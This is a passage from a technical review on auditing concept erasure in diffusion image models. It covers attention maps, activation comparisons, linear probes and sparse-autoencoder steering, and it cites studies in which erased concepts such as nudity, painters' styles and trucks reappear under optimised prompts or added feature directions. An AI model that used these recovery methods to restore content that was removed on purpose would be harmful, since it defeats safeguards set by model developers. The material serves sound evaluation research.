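The attention in the measured layers may not be what changed first. A map depends on queries as well as keys, and the queries in the 16×16 layers come from image features that earlier layers have processed. Four cross-attention layers, along with convolutions and self-attention, come before the first 16×16 layer, and a change in any of them could alter the later maps within a single step. The SPARE paper doesn't specify which layers its add-on modifies, so changes in these earlier layers remain possible. Even if the attention weights did change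 first, that wouldn't establish how much of the change in the image they account for.

Another result in the same paper suggests caution about comparing maps by eye. Mola and colleagues tried to find the steps at which two concepts diverge by measuring how similar the maps for their prompts were, but gave up because many generated images have their subject in the centre, which made the maps too hard to tell apart. A useful control for the gas pump experiment would be the original model's map for "garbage truck", from the same noise and at the same step. If the erased model's map for "gas pump" matched it closely, and matched the maps of other replacements much less well, that would be good evidence that the phrase now behaves like "garbage truck" in those layers.

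### Scattered and concentrated attention

In a larger study, *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the target word's attention spreads across the image. They tested six erasure methods on 5,056 prompts, which combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car", and generated four images per prompt. If an edit erased "car", they also counted "red car" and "small red wooden car" as part of the target. Target accuracy was the share of target prompts for which the object still appeared.

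They also ran prompts that give the erased object an attribute and add a second object, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", and checked whether the second object took on the attribute. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, evaluated with CLIP. SPM trains a small adapter for each concept.

| Model | Target accuracy (%) | Other object takes on the attribute (%) |
|---|---|---|
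| Original | 92.7 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 60.0 |

In unedited models, a word's attention is concentrated when its object appears in the image and diffuse when the object is missing. Saha and colleagues found the reverse after erasure. When an edit failed and the erased horse or couch still appeared, the word's attention scattered over the background and other irrelevant regions. When the edit succeeded, the attention stayed concentrated. Across methods, they report a strong positive correlation between target accuracy and a normalised measure of attention spread, with RECE low on both. Attention fell on irrelevant regions more with UCE and SPM than with the other methods.

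They call this finding counterintuitive, but the gas pump example suggests an explanation for the successful erasures. A model that no longer draws a horse draws something else, and the word "horse" may attend to that. The failures are more puzzling because the horse is in the picture while the word "horse" attends to the background. Other tokens may supply the horse, as they did for the puppy in the MACE paper, or the edited word may still add a little of the horse at many positions.

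The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Saha and colleagues discuss it without giving a formula for the spread or a correlation coefficient. The six methods' average accuracies on the target lie between 23% and 34%, a narrow range, and the methods differ in many ways besides attention.

The result could also depend on the formula used to measure how concentrated a map is. One natural measure is entropy, calculated after rescaling the map's weights to sum to 1. On a 16×16 grid, entropy ranges from 0, when all the weight is at one position, to $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$, when the weight is uniform. But rescaling removes the map's overall strength, so a word that has lost nearly all its attention could still score as highly concentrated.

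Despite these doubts, the finding affects how to interpret attention maps. A concentrated map for "horse" suggests that the image contains a horse if the model is unedited, but that it doesn't if the concept has been erased. Interpreting an erased model's maps in the usual way would therefore often lead to the wrong conclusion.

Maps for words other than the target can also change. After Saha and colleagues erased "bench", attention for "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. In another example they erased "couch", but the couch still appeared, and attention for "large" moved from the couch to a donut. These maps help explain the images because they show where "wooden" and "large" now apply. Comparing only the maps for the target token would miss these changes.

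### Erasing a concept by shrinking its map

Forget-Me-Not uses the attention map as the thing to change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, start with a few images of the target, add noise to them, and run the U-Net on them with a prompt that names the target. The loss is the total squared size of the target's maps in all cross-attention layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{a \in A_t} \big\lVert a^{[n]} \big\rVert^2$$

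Here $A_t$ is the set of attention maps at step $t$, and $a^{[n]}$ is the part of a map for the target's tokens. Training changes the weights to lower this sum, and takes as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compared training the whole U-Net with training only cross-attention. Both could remove a concept, but training the whole U-Net damaged the model in fewer steps. In one case, where the target was broccoli, the model collapsed before it had forgotten the concept.

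Forget-Me-Not trains the model to reduce attention to the target's word, so a blank map afterward shows only that training achieved its objective. Saha and colleagues didn't test this method, and the pattern they found may not extend to it. When Forget-Me-Not succeeds, attention to the target's word should be faint everywhere, whatever the shape of the remaining map.

The loss does not include the values, so the value matrices can affect it only by altering the image features from which later layers compute their queries. The value vectors for "Elon Musk" may therefore change little, while the image positions stop attending to them. Since the softmax weights at each position sum to 1, the attention that the name loses goes to the other tokens, and what the model draws instead depends on them. The loss, like ESD's, doesn't specify a substitute. When Zhang and colleagues removed "naked" from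 Stable Diffusion 2.1, one prompt that had produced a naked man then produced a group of smiling women.

Zhang and colleagues define forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content, which is a more modest aim than removing the content. To measure this separation with their memorization score, they find the text vector that best makes a model reproduce certain pictures, in both the original and the edited model, and compare each vector with the one for the concept's name. After erasure, the similarity fell from 0.943 to 0.848 for Elon Musk, from 0.877 to 0.808 for "horse" and from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh. The name described the pictures less accurately than before, but a model with these lower scores could still be able to draw them.

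Suppressing attention was also an unreliable way to remove objects. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of stylised images, Mola and colleagues list Forget-Me-Not as removing 88.5% of erased styles but only 45.6% of erased objects, compared with 92.2% of objects for ESD and 94.3% for UCE. Forget-Me-Not preserved other objects better, at 90.6% compared with 55.8% for ESD and 39.4% for UCE, so its lower removal rate for objects is probably due in part to a gentler edit.

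### Location and content

If the map for "church" still outlines a building after an edit, that isn't enough to show that the model still encodes the concept of a church. The map leaves out the values, which carry the information the word adds to the image.

Take a single image position near the roofline and a prompt with two tokens, "church" and "photo", which receive weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Let each value be one number, where a positive output makes a steeple more likely and a negative output makes it less likely. If both values are 1, the output is

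$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.$$

Now suppose an edit changes the value for "church" to −1 and leaves the keys alone. The output becomes

$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.8.$$

The map still gives "church" a weight of 0.9 at this position, but the word now suppresses the steeple. An edit can also change the map without changing the output. If it restores the values to 1 and swaps the weights, so that "church" receives 0.1 and "photo" 0.9, the output is 1, as it was before the edit, even though the map for "church" has lost almost 90% of its strength at this position.

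In a full U-Net, editing the values alone would keep the attention maps identical only in the first cross-attention layer at the first denoising step. After that, the altered output would change the image features and therefore the later queries. Actual edits also rarely change only the values. UCE, for example, changes keys and values together. Even if a word's map survives an edit, the word may no longer contribute what it used to.

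Image editing relies on this division between maps and values. According to *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, the editing method Prompt-to-Prompt modifies cross-attention maps to preserve an image's layout while the text changes. When Tang and colleagues held the layout fixed in this way and changed only an adjective, the whole image changed, including parts far from the noun the adjective described. Some methods use the maps only to locate a concept. For example, *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the original model's maps for an erased concept to find where it might reappear, and replaces that region of the latent with noise.

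The mouse example complicates the claim that maps carry no information about content. If one group of heads responds mainly to animals, a strong map in those heads suggests that the model is processing the word as an animal. But Park and colleagues rank heads by comparing image features with words through each head's key matrix, and UCE rewrites those matrices. A head that responded to animals in the original model may respond to something else after the edit, so a researcher would have to rank the heads again.

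A surviving map could at most support the claim that the concept is decodable. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise the outline of a steeple from the map for "church". But that outline could come from the queries, which reflect the picture so far, so the classifier might only be detecting a tall building that other words had put there.

A direct test would swap the maps and the values separately. One could run SPARE's edited model on "gas pump" with the original model's attention maps at every cross-attention layer and step, while keeping the edited model's own values. If it still drew a garbage truck, the changed maps would not be necessary for the substitution. One could then use the original values with the edited maps. If the model drew a gas pump, the redirection would lie mainly in the values. Otherwise, the edited maps or the layers outside cross-attention would have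 to account for the remaining difference.

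## Comparing hidden activations of the original and the erased model

A layer's activations combine where a word acts, what it adds there and what the network has already computed about the picture, so they can show more of an edit's effect than attention maps can. Model diffing, as researchers call comparing two versions of a network, depends heavily on the inputs given to them.

### Same inputs or separate paths

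To see how an edit affects "a photo of a cat" at step 25 of 50, a researcher can give both models the same latent, step number and text conditioning, and run each U-Net once. Any difference in the activations must then come from the edited weights. Alternatively, the researcher can start both models from the same noise, let each follow its own predictions for 24 steps, and record the activations at step 25. This takes only two ordinary generation runs, and most published comparisons seem to work this way.

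By step 25, however, the two latents are no longer the same. If the erased model is drawing a dog, its latent contains a half-formed dog, and its activations will describe a dog whatever the weights still hold about cats. Write $h_N$ and $h_E$ for a layer's activations in the original and erased models, and $z_N$ and $z_E$ for the latents that each model has reached. The difference along separate paths splits into two parts:

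$$h_E(z_E) - h_N(z_N) = \big[h_E(z_N) - h_N(z_N)\big] + \big[h_E(z_E) - h_E(z_N)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the edited weights on a fixed latent, which a matched-input comparison measures. The second is the effect of the changed picture. In an invented example, a unit that responds to cat ears has a value of 10 in the original model. In the erased model, its value is 8 on the original model's latent and 1 on the erased model's own latent. When each model follows its own path, the drop is 9, but the edit directly accounts for only 2 of that at this step.

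At the first step the second bracket is zero, because both models start from the same noise. But a picture's identity mostly emerges later, so researchers usually want to compare later steps too, which means choosing a latent. The original model's latent for a cat prompt already contains a cat, and the layers can respond to that cat even without the prompt.

Wang and colleagues erased "horse" with six methods and compared the activations of the original and erased models along separate denoising paths. For 50 prompt templates per concept, they recorded the output of the middle block's cross-attention layer at step 25, averaged it over image positions, and calculated how far it had shifted from the original model's output. With TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons associated with the target, the average shift was 15.82 for horse prompts, 8.82 for ponies, donkeys and deer, and 3.10 for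 castles and cars.

Wang and colleagues used the same random seeds for both models so that the differences would reflect the edit. But a shared seed fixes only the first latent, and after that each model follows its own denoising path. STEREO moved the activations for related animals further than those for horses, and it also preserved only 14.7% of the original performance on concepts related to "horse". Many of its donkey prompts had presumably stopped leading to a donkey by step 25, in which case part of the shift came from the changed picture. Separate paths suit the paper's purpose, since its theorem concerns everything that changes when a prompt runs through the edited model, but the resulting distances don't measure how differently the two sets of weights treat the same input.

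There seems to be only one direct check of how much this matters, and it is small. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the original model with a version from which UCE had erased "cat". They measured how strongly features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components, distinguished cat prompts from dog prompts. They did this once with each model following its own path, and once with both models receiving the original model's latent, step and text conditioning.

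The features that weakened most along separate paths also weakened on matched inputs, where the median feature kept only 10%, 3% and 13% of its original contrast at the three blocks examined. The weakening was therefore not just a result of the changed picture. Comparing the models along separate paths correctly showed that the cat signal had weakened, but only 8 of the 30 top features (ten per block) were the same when ranked again on matched inputs. These results cover one concept and one erasure method, so they may not generalise.

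### Building a linear probe

Two activations can be far apart for reasons unrelated to cats. To test for a link, a researcher can train a linear probe to sort activations by concept.

The probe needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a cat on a street" and "a dog on a street". For each concept in their audit, Shi and colleagues wrote four such pairs in each of five types of scene and ran every pair with ten seeds, which gives 200 cases. They kept a case only if the original model drew the concept for the prompt that named it and not for the other, and the erased model failed to draw it. They used three types of scene for finding features, one for choosing settings and one for testing. Splitting by scene prevents near-copies of the same picture from appearing in both training and testing. The ten seeds recurred across the split, so only the scenes were new in testing.

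For an erased model, the choice of the other prompt in each pair matters more than usual. Suppose an edit redirects "cat" to "dog". A probe may separate cat prompts from truck prompts only because the erased model treats "cat" as "dog", and dogs differ from trucks. Comparing "cat" with the anchor concept, "dog", is a stricter test. If a probe can't separate the two at a layer where they are easy to separate in the original model, that is evidence that the redirection is complete at that layer.

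The next choice is which layer and step to compare. In *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features*, Meng, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that activations near the input and output of unedited U-Nets contain noise from the diffusion process. This noise fades through the down blocks, is hardly noticeable in the first half of the up blocks, and then returns. *SCALEX (2025)*, a method for finding concepts in diffusion models, instead uses the middle layer, which the paper describes as linear and stable.

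The accuracy of a probe on an erased model is likely to depend a good deal on the layer and step chosen, so results from a single layer or step could mislead. Wang and colleagues' estimate of how much castle overlaps with its neighbours was 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. At step 25, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers. The ranking of the five concepts was much more stable than the values.

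The activations also need to be reduced in size. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the middle block has 64 image positions with 1,280 numbers at each, and researchers often average over the positions to get one vector per image. Averaging discards location and dilutes small details. A cross on a roof that affects two of the 64 positions contributes 1/32 of its local strength to the average. Small objects can still be detected, though. When Wang and colleagues averaged the activations for "sunglasses", the nearest concepts were still eyeglasses, goggles and similar objects.

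The probe is then a logistic regression on the averaged vector $h$,

$$p(\text{cat}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the diffusion model frozen. Accuracy on the training examples means nothing here. Three types of scene provide at most 120 cat activations and 120 dog activations, and a linear rule with 1,280 weights can almost always fit 240 examples perfectly, even with random labels. Only accuracy on new scenes counts.

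One can train the probe on the original model's activations and test it on the erased model's, or train a new probe on the erased model's activations. If the transferred probe fails and the new one succeeds, the concept is still decodable but the edit has changed how the activations represent it. Only the new probe's failure can support a claim that the concept is no longer decodable, and that claim covers only linear decoding at that layer.

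### Controls

High accuracy on new scenes still isn't conclusive, because the probe may be detecting only a trace of the word "cat" that passed through the edited matrices. The invented results below, for 40 cat prompts and 40 dog prompts in new scenes, show how that accuracy could be misleading.

| Source of the activations | Correct out of 80 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 78 |
| Erased model | 65 |
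| Erased model, labels shuffled before training | 41 |
| Untrained network of the same shape | 63 |

The erased model's score of 65 would give no reason to think its weights hold anything about cats, because an untrained network with random weights scores 63, and the difference is well within chance for 80 examples. The untrained network holds no information about cats, so its score must come from the text. The score with shuffled labels is close to the 40 expected from guessing, so the probe isn't benefiting from a leak between training and testing. If the untrained network had scored 45, the erased model's 65 would have been evidence that the trained weights make the concept easier to decode.

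An untrained network is a lenient comparison because any training on images makes a network better at telling objects apart. The best comparison would be a model trained on everything except cats. *Erased, but Not Gone (2026)* reports this control for image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. A linear probe on the original classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on ten kinds of object, recognised the class to be forgotten 98.2% of the time. A probe on a classifier retrained without that class recognised it 45.1% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. General visual features were enough to recognise nearly half the examples of a class that the network had never learned. Retraining Stable Diffusion without cats would take far more compute, but a researcher could run the same control on a small diffusion model.

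Low accuracy also needs checking, because a linear probe can miss information that other classifiers would find. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering (2026)*, which studies text representations, tested its erasure method with a small neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On short biographies from which the method had erased gender, these classifiers predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always choosing the more common gender. Failure by several different classifiers is better evidence that a concept is no longer decodable than failure by one.

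### Where the signal comes from

A probe can also succeed because the input already contains the concept. Suppose a researcher gives a UCE-edited model noised photographs of churches and other buildings, with an empty prompt, and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. The edit can affect only the keys and values for the empty prompt, and it changes them little unless the prompt's vectors resemble the vector for "church". Even without running the experiment, we can predict that the probe should work almost as well on the edited model as on the original.

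This result would show that the unchanged layers respond to a picture of a church, but little about whether the model can produce one, since an image classifier also responds to churches but can't generate images. The table lists the possible combinations for a UCE-edited model. In each case, the examples without a church would differ from those with one only in whatever supplies the concept.

| Latent | Prompt | What a successful probe for "church" would show |
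|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Names a church | A trace of the word passes through the edited matrices |
| Noised photograph of a plain building | Names a church | The same, at a step where details form |
| Noised photograph of a church | Empty | The unchanged layers respond to the picture |
| Noised photograph of a church | Names a church | Either of these, without separating them |

Only the first two rows test the pathway that UCE redirected. Even there, the untrained network remains a necessary control.

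Separate denoising paths can also bring the concept into the latent. If an edit is incomplete and the model generates a slightly church-like building, later activations will reflect that building. A probe at step 40 can then detect the concept because a little of it leaked into the image in the first few steps. When Lu and colleagues gave a UCE-edited model an image that the original model had denoised for only 5 of 50 steps, the edited model produced Van Gogh's style again. In *TINA+ (2026)*, middle-block activations in ESD-erased models formed distinct clusters for church, parachute and two other objects under an empty prompt, but the starting noise had been optimised to bring out each object.

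Noised photographs are much more informative for ESD-u, because its edited layers may have lost their response to churches. Comparing the two models' activations on the same noised photographs would measure that loss directly, and a newly trained probe would show whether the erased model's activations still distinguish churches from other buildings.

### What studies of erased models have measured

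No published study seems to have trained a linear probe to test whether a concept can still be decoded from a text-to-image U-Net after erasure. The closest results are about the directions that probes and similar methods find.

Shi and colleagues tested 67 combinations of concept and erasure method by adding the direction found by a linear probe to the erased model's activations during image generation. In the more favourable of their two setups, a detector found the erased concept in an average of only 5% of test images. Only 4 of the 67 combinations met their criterion for recovery. Adding the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt raised the detection rate to 20%. A direction that separates two sets of activations well may capture a small, consistent difference that has little effect on later layers.

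Research on language models found a similar gap between the information a probe can decode and the information a network uses. *LEACE (2023)* removed part-of-speech information from BERT, and the results suggested that the information's causal effect was concentrated in layer 11, whereas linear probes had worked best on earlier layers. The layer with the highest probe accuracy in an erased U-Net may likewise have little influence on the image.

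*Evaluating Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a student course project by Ellement at the University of Toronto, compares feature directions for animals before and after erasure. Ellement used ESD to erase "cat" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained a sparse autoencoder on one up-block layer of the edited model. The direction for each animal was the average feature vector for prompts about that animal minus the average for generic prompts. After erasure, cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) rose from 0.68 to 0.83 for cat and dog, and from 0.59 to 0.87 for dog and animals in general. All eight pairs became more similar, which Ellement interprets as separate animals merging into a general "animal" representation.

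That could be a real side effect of ESD, but the comparison can't establish it. The "before" figures come from a model from which Ellement had erased Van Gogh, with a separately trained autoencoder, so differences between the two autoencoders could account for some of the change. The autoencoder also approximated the layer's activations poorly. When its output replaced them, a dog prompt produced blobs of fur, eyes and paws. Each prompt also followed its own denoising path, so if cat prompts now led to pictures of some other animal, that alone would have moved the cat direction toward "animal".

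### Similar paths without a Van Gogh

Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared activations over the whole generation process at the U-Net's bottleneck (its middle block) and at the last down block before it. They used the original model's path for "a painting in the style of van gogh" as the reference. To give distances from this path a scale, they also ran the original model with "a painting of starry night by van gogh", with "a photorealistic image of a sports car", and from a different seed. All the other runs shared one seed.

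Erased models given the target prompt stayed fairly close to the reference path, although they didn't produce Van Gogh paintings. Beerens and colleagues also found prompts, by optimisation, that made the erased models paint like Van Gogh again. The paths for these prompts were about as far from the reference as the path for the sports car. They conclude that erasure leaves the information in the U-Net and changes how the network responds to text. They plot the distances but give no numbers.

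The rest of the prompt may be enough to explain why the paths under the target prompt stayed close. Both models received the words "a painting in the style of" and started from the same noise, so both probably produced a painting, perhaps with a similar layout. The distance between two activations includes every difference between them, and style may account for only a small part. Suppose layout and medium contribute a component of length 10 to an activation, and Van Gogh's style adds a component of length 2 at right angles to it. Removing the style entirely would move the activation by 2, while replacing the painting with a sports car could move it by 10 or more. The erased model's activations would then be close to the original's even if none of the style were left.

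The sports car is a weak baseline because it differs from the reference in both subject and medium. A better one would be the original model's path for "a painting", or for "a painting in the style of Monet", from the same seed. If those paths were as close to the reference as the erased models' paths, the closeness would only show that the erased models were still making paintings. Successful redirection should also produce this closeness, because an edit that sends "Van Gogh" to "art" should make the model follow roughly the path the original model takes for a generic painting.

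The distant paths are just as hard to interpret. An optimised prompt specifies little about subject or layout, so it probably led to a different composition, which would increase the distance whether or not the style was present. Neither a small nor a large distance in these layers therefore shows whether Van Gogh's style is present. The best evidence that the erased models could still reproduce his style is the images that the optimised prompts produced, and the activation distances add little to it.

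## Auditing erased models with sparse autoencoder features

A probe tests whether a classifier can read a concept from the activations, and a distance measures how far an edit moved them. Testing whether the later layers would still act on the concept requires restoring part of the original signal and looking at the resulting image. Shi and colleagues designed an audit that does this. They find the internal responses to a concept that weakened after erasure, add the original model's version of those responses to the erased model while it generates an image, and check whether the concept reappears.

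### One set of features for both models

A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder describes the activation with a few directions, called features, from a much larger learned set. Researchers hope that each feature matches something a person could name, such as fur or a wheel. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast relative of SDXL, and found that turning single features on or off changed the image in interpretable ways.

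Shi and colleagues use a Top-K autoencoder. For an activation $\tilde h$, rescaled so that all its channels have a similar range, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(\tilde h - b) + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d\,z + b.$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder sums the columns of $W_d$, each multiplied by its feature's score, to produce an approximation $\hat h$ of the activation. Training minimises the squared distance between $\tilde h$ and $\hat h$. For a layer with 1,280 channels there are 5,120 features, of which at most 32 are active at any image position.

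Ellement trained a separate autoencoder for each model. Shi and colleagues instead train one on only the original model's activations, then freeze it and use it to encode both the original and erased models. Each feature is therefore the same direction in both, so a drop in its value reflects a change in the activations. Surkov and colleagues' autoencoder also worked on the ordinary SDXL model without further training, which gives some reason to expect an autoencoder to transfer between related models.

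However, the features describe only what the original model did, so the frozen autoencoder could miss a response to cats that an edit had moved into a new direction. On new scenes, it also explained on average only 51% of the variance in the original model's activations and 45% in the erased models'.

Researchers have mostly trained a separate autoencoder for each location in the network, according to *SharedSAE* (2026). Shi and colleagues do this for three of the 38 locations in the U-Net where they can record activations. They use two rules to choose the three, and run the whole audit once for each rule. Both rules start from the average shift in a location's activations when the prompt changes from the paired concept to the target, say from "dog" to "cat". One divides the shift by its spread across prompts and seeds, which favours consistent effects. The other divides it by the size of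 the activations under the paired-concept prompts, which favours shifts that are large relative to those activations.

Suppose one block shifts by 2 with a spread of 1 and a background of 100, and another shifts by 10 with a spread of 10 and a background of 50. The consistency rule divides shift by spread, which gives scores of 2 and 1. The relative-size rule divides shift by background, which gives 0.02 and 0.2, so the two rules rank the blocks in opposite order. In the actual audits, the two rules never produced the same three blocks.

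### Specificity and persistence

Every concept has paired prompts like those described earlier for cats and dogs. A truck becomes a car, Pikachu becomes a yellow cartoon bear, and "in the style of Van Gogh" becomes a phrase describing a traditional realist painting of the same subject. For each pair and seed, Shi and colleagues take a feature's average value under the target prompt, subtract its average under the other prompt, and call the difference the contrast.

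Write $\mu_N$ and $\mu_E$ for a feature's average contrast in the original and erased models, and $s_N$ for the standard deviation of its contrast in the original model. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the two scores are

$$A = \frac{|\mu_N|}{s_N}, \qquad R = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N},\,0,\,1\right).$$

$A$ is the feature's specificity, which is high when the original model's contrast is large and steady. $R$ is its persistence, the share of the contrast that remains after erasure. Clipping sets $R$ to 0 if erasure reverses the contrast and to 1 if erasure strengthens it.

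Suppose an invented feature has a contrast of 2.0 in the original model, a contrast of 0.3 in the erased model and a spread of 0.5. Then $A = 2.0/0.5 = 4$ and $R = 0.3/2.0 = 0.15$. The audit ranks features by $A(1-R)$, so this one scores $4 \times 0.85 = 3.4$. If its contrast in the erased model were 1.8 instead, $R$ would be 0.9 and the score only 0.4. Features that were strongly tied to the concept and lost that tie therefore rank highest.

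A feature can have a low $R$ and still respond strongly to the erased concept. In the original model, the invented feature might average 2.5 for cats and 0.5 for dogs. An erased contrast of 0.3 could come from averages of 0.8 and 0.5, where the feature barely responds to cats any more, or from 2.5 and 2.2, where it responds to cats exactly as before but now responds to dogs too. The persistence score is the same in both cases.

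As intended, the features selected under the consistency rule distinguished target prompts from paired prompts less well in the erased model than in the original. For a target prompt and a paired prompt picked at random from the test scenes, a selected feature had the higher value for the target about 75% of the time in the original model and 55% in the erased one, compared with 50% by chance. For cats erased with UCE, this weakening also appeared when both models received identical inputs, although many of the top features changed.

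### Adding the old signal back

A weakened contrast is a correlation between prompts and activations. To test whether it affects the picture, Shi and colleagues combine the ten top-ranked features at each of the three blocks into one vector. Each feature's direction is weighted by its contrast in the original model, so the invented feature above would contribute 2.0 times its direction. They multiply this vector by a strength and add it to the erased model's activations at every image position, without changing the weights, the prompt or the starting noise. The vector is the same for every prompt and seed, so it can't be tuned to a particular image.

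They take some care to keep the autoencoder's errors, which spoiled Ellement's dog picture, out of the result. Instead of replacing the activation with the autoencoder's approximation, they keep whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. With $\pi$ for the list of feature values to add and $\alpha$ for the strength, the new activation is

$$\tilde h' = \big[W_d(z + \alpha\pi) + b\big] + \big[\tilde h - (W_d z + b)\big] = \tilde h + \alpha W_d\,\pi.$$

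Everything cancels except the added direction. An earlier version of the audit tested this by training worse and worse autoencoders at the block that mattered most for cats. Explained variance fell from 78% to 47%, but cats were still detected in 77% to 89% of images.

The main control is a random direction, which has the same strength, number of features and values but assigns the values to features that the audit didn't select. This control is needed because a strong push can change a picture whatever its direction. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that steering with autoencoder features often produced severe visual artifacts and activations unlike any the model produces on its own. Shi and colleagues checked for such activations in most of their audits. On average, 0.42% of the altered values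 fell outside the erased model's usual range, compared with 0.22% when nothing was added and 0.32% when the original model drew the concept. This check excludes only crude disruption, because each value could be in range while the combination was still abnormal.

A detector then scores each image for the target concept. Shi and colleagues choose the strength using one type of scene and report results on another. They count a concept as recovered if the detection rate is at least 20 percentage points higher than with the random direction and the difference is significant in a paired statistical test.

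### How often the concept came back

The study covers six erasure methods and thirteen concepts (four objects, four painters, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity), which makes 78 combinations. It excludes eleven because too few of their cases qualified, mostly because the erased model still drew the concept on ordinary prompts. Erasure failed in this way in 21% of all candidate cases. The results for the remaining 67 combinations therefore apply only to cases where the erased model no longer drew the concept on ordinary prompts.

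Of the 67 combinations, 22 recovered under the consistency rule, 37 under the relative-size rule, and 40 under at least one of the two. Those 40 include 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity and 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted content. All five style combinations that recovered involved the pointillist Georges Seurat, and none involving Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner did.

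A combination counts as recovered if either rule succeeds, which gives it two chances, though the relative-size rule alone would give nearly the same total. A more serious problem is that Shi and colleagues made some of their choices, including how to compute the added values, after seeing test results. They also ran most of the relative-size audits on test scenes they had already inspected. They therefore call the whole comparison exploratory.

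To find out what makes a direction effective, they also tested directions built without images of the target, matched in size to their own. The table gives the average share of test images in which the detector found the concept, using the relative-size rule. The "all" column includes nudity.

| Direction added to the erased model | All 67 | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features that weakened after erasure | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
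| Features chosen by SAeUron's rule | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Features with the largest contrast | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Dense difference of average activations | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Linear-probe direction | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Weakened features of another concept | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Random features | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The rule in the second row comes from *SAeUron* (2025), a method that erases concepts by turning down autoencoder features during generation. Cassano and colleagues describe the rule as favouring features that account for a larger share of the total activation when the concept is present than when it is absent.

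The low rates for random features and for features of another concept show that the recoveries depend on the particular direction of the push and are not explained by its size. Shi and colleagues also used the consistency rule to test a direction built from features whose contrast had survived erasure. These features gave an average rate of only 0.04, compared with 0.22 for the weakened ones. This makes sense if the surviving responses are already present in the erased model and were not enough to produce the concept.

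For painters' styles, by contrast, the dense direction, which uses all channels and no autoencoder, outperformed every sparse one. It met the recovery margin for 9 of the 14 combinations with Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. For Monet after ESD-u it reached 0.88, while the main direction stayed at zero. So the audit fails with painters partly because of how it builds its direction. A style may affect many features slightly, in which case a sum of thirty features would capture little of it.

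### Edits to cross-attention and edits around it

Results counted separately by erasure method differ between the edits that change cross-attention and the one that does not. SPEED changes only the value matrices, and SDErasure, as used here, fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers.

| Method | Part of the U-Net it changed | Testable concepts | Recovered, consistency rule | Recovered, either rule |
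|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| SPEED | Cross-attention | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| SDErasure | Cross-attention | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| ESD-u | Everything except cross-attention | 13 | 0 | 5 |

ESD-x and ESD-u share a training objective, so they make the cleanest comparison. Shi and colleagues compared the edited weights with the originals and found that their ESD-x model had changed the queries and output projections of cross-attention as well as the keys and values, but no convolution or self-attention layer. When the original model's response to "cat" is inserted into such a network, most of the layers that process it are unchanged, so recovery is unsurprising.

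In the ESD-u model, the added signal passes through convolutions, self-attention and feed-forward layers that the edit has changed. With the consistency rule, none of the thirteen concepts recovered. Cats appeared in 10% of test images, compared with 53% for ESD-x. With the relative-size rule, five concepts recovered: bicycle, truck, Seurat, Stormtrooper and nudity. For objects, this rule tends to choose blocks nearer the end of the network, so the signal passes through fewer edited layers before reaching the image. That could explain the difference, but changing the rule also changes the autoencoders, the features and the strength, and Shi and colleagues warn against attributing it to location alone.

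There are fewer ESD-u recoveries, but each is more informative because the method's design does not guarantee that the layers drawing the concept stay intact. In the best example, the detector found a truck in 79% of test images, and nearly all of those images also kept the rest of the scene. At least some of the edited layers can evidently still turn that signal into a truck. But this edit used only a fifth of the training steps in the ESD paper, and a longer run might have damaged these layers more.

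### Fur without a cat

A detector may respond to parts and textures as well as whole objects, which inflates some of the rates. For bicycles, the relative-size rule gave a rate of 1.00 for all five testable methods. The test prompts asked for a person with a bicycle, and a person detector found a person in 99% to 100% of the original and erased models' images but in only 1% of the images with the added direction. In those images, repeated bicycle frames had filled the picture and displaced the rider.

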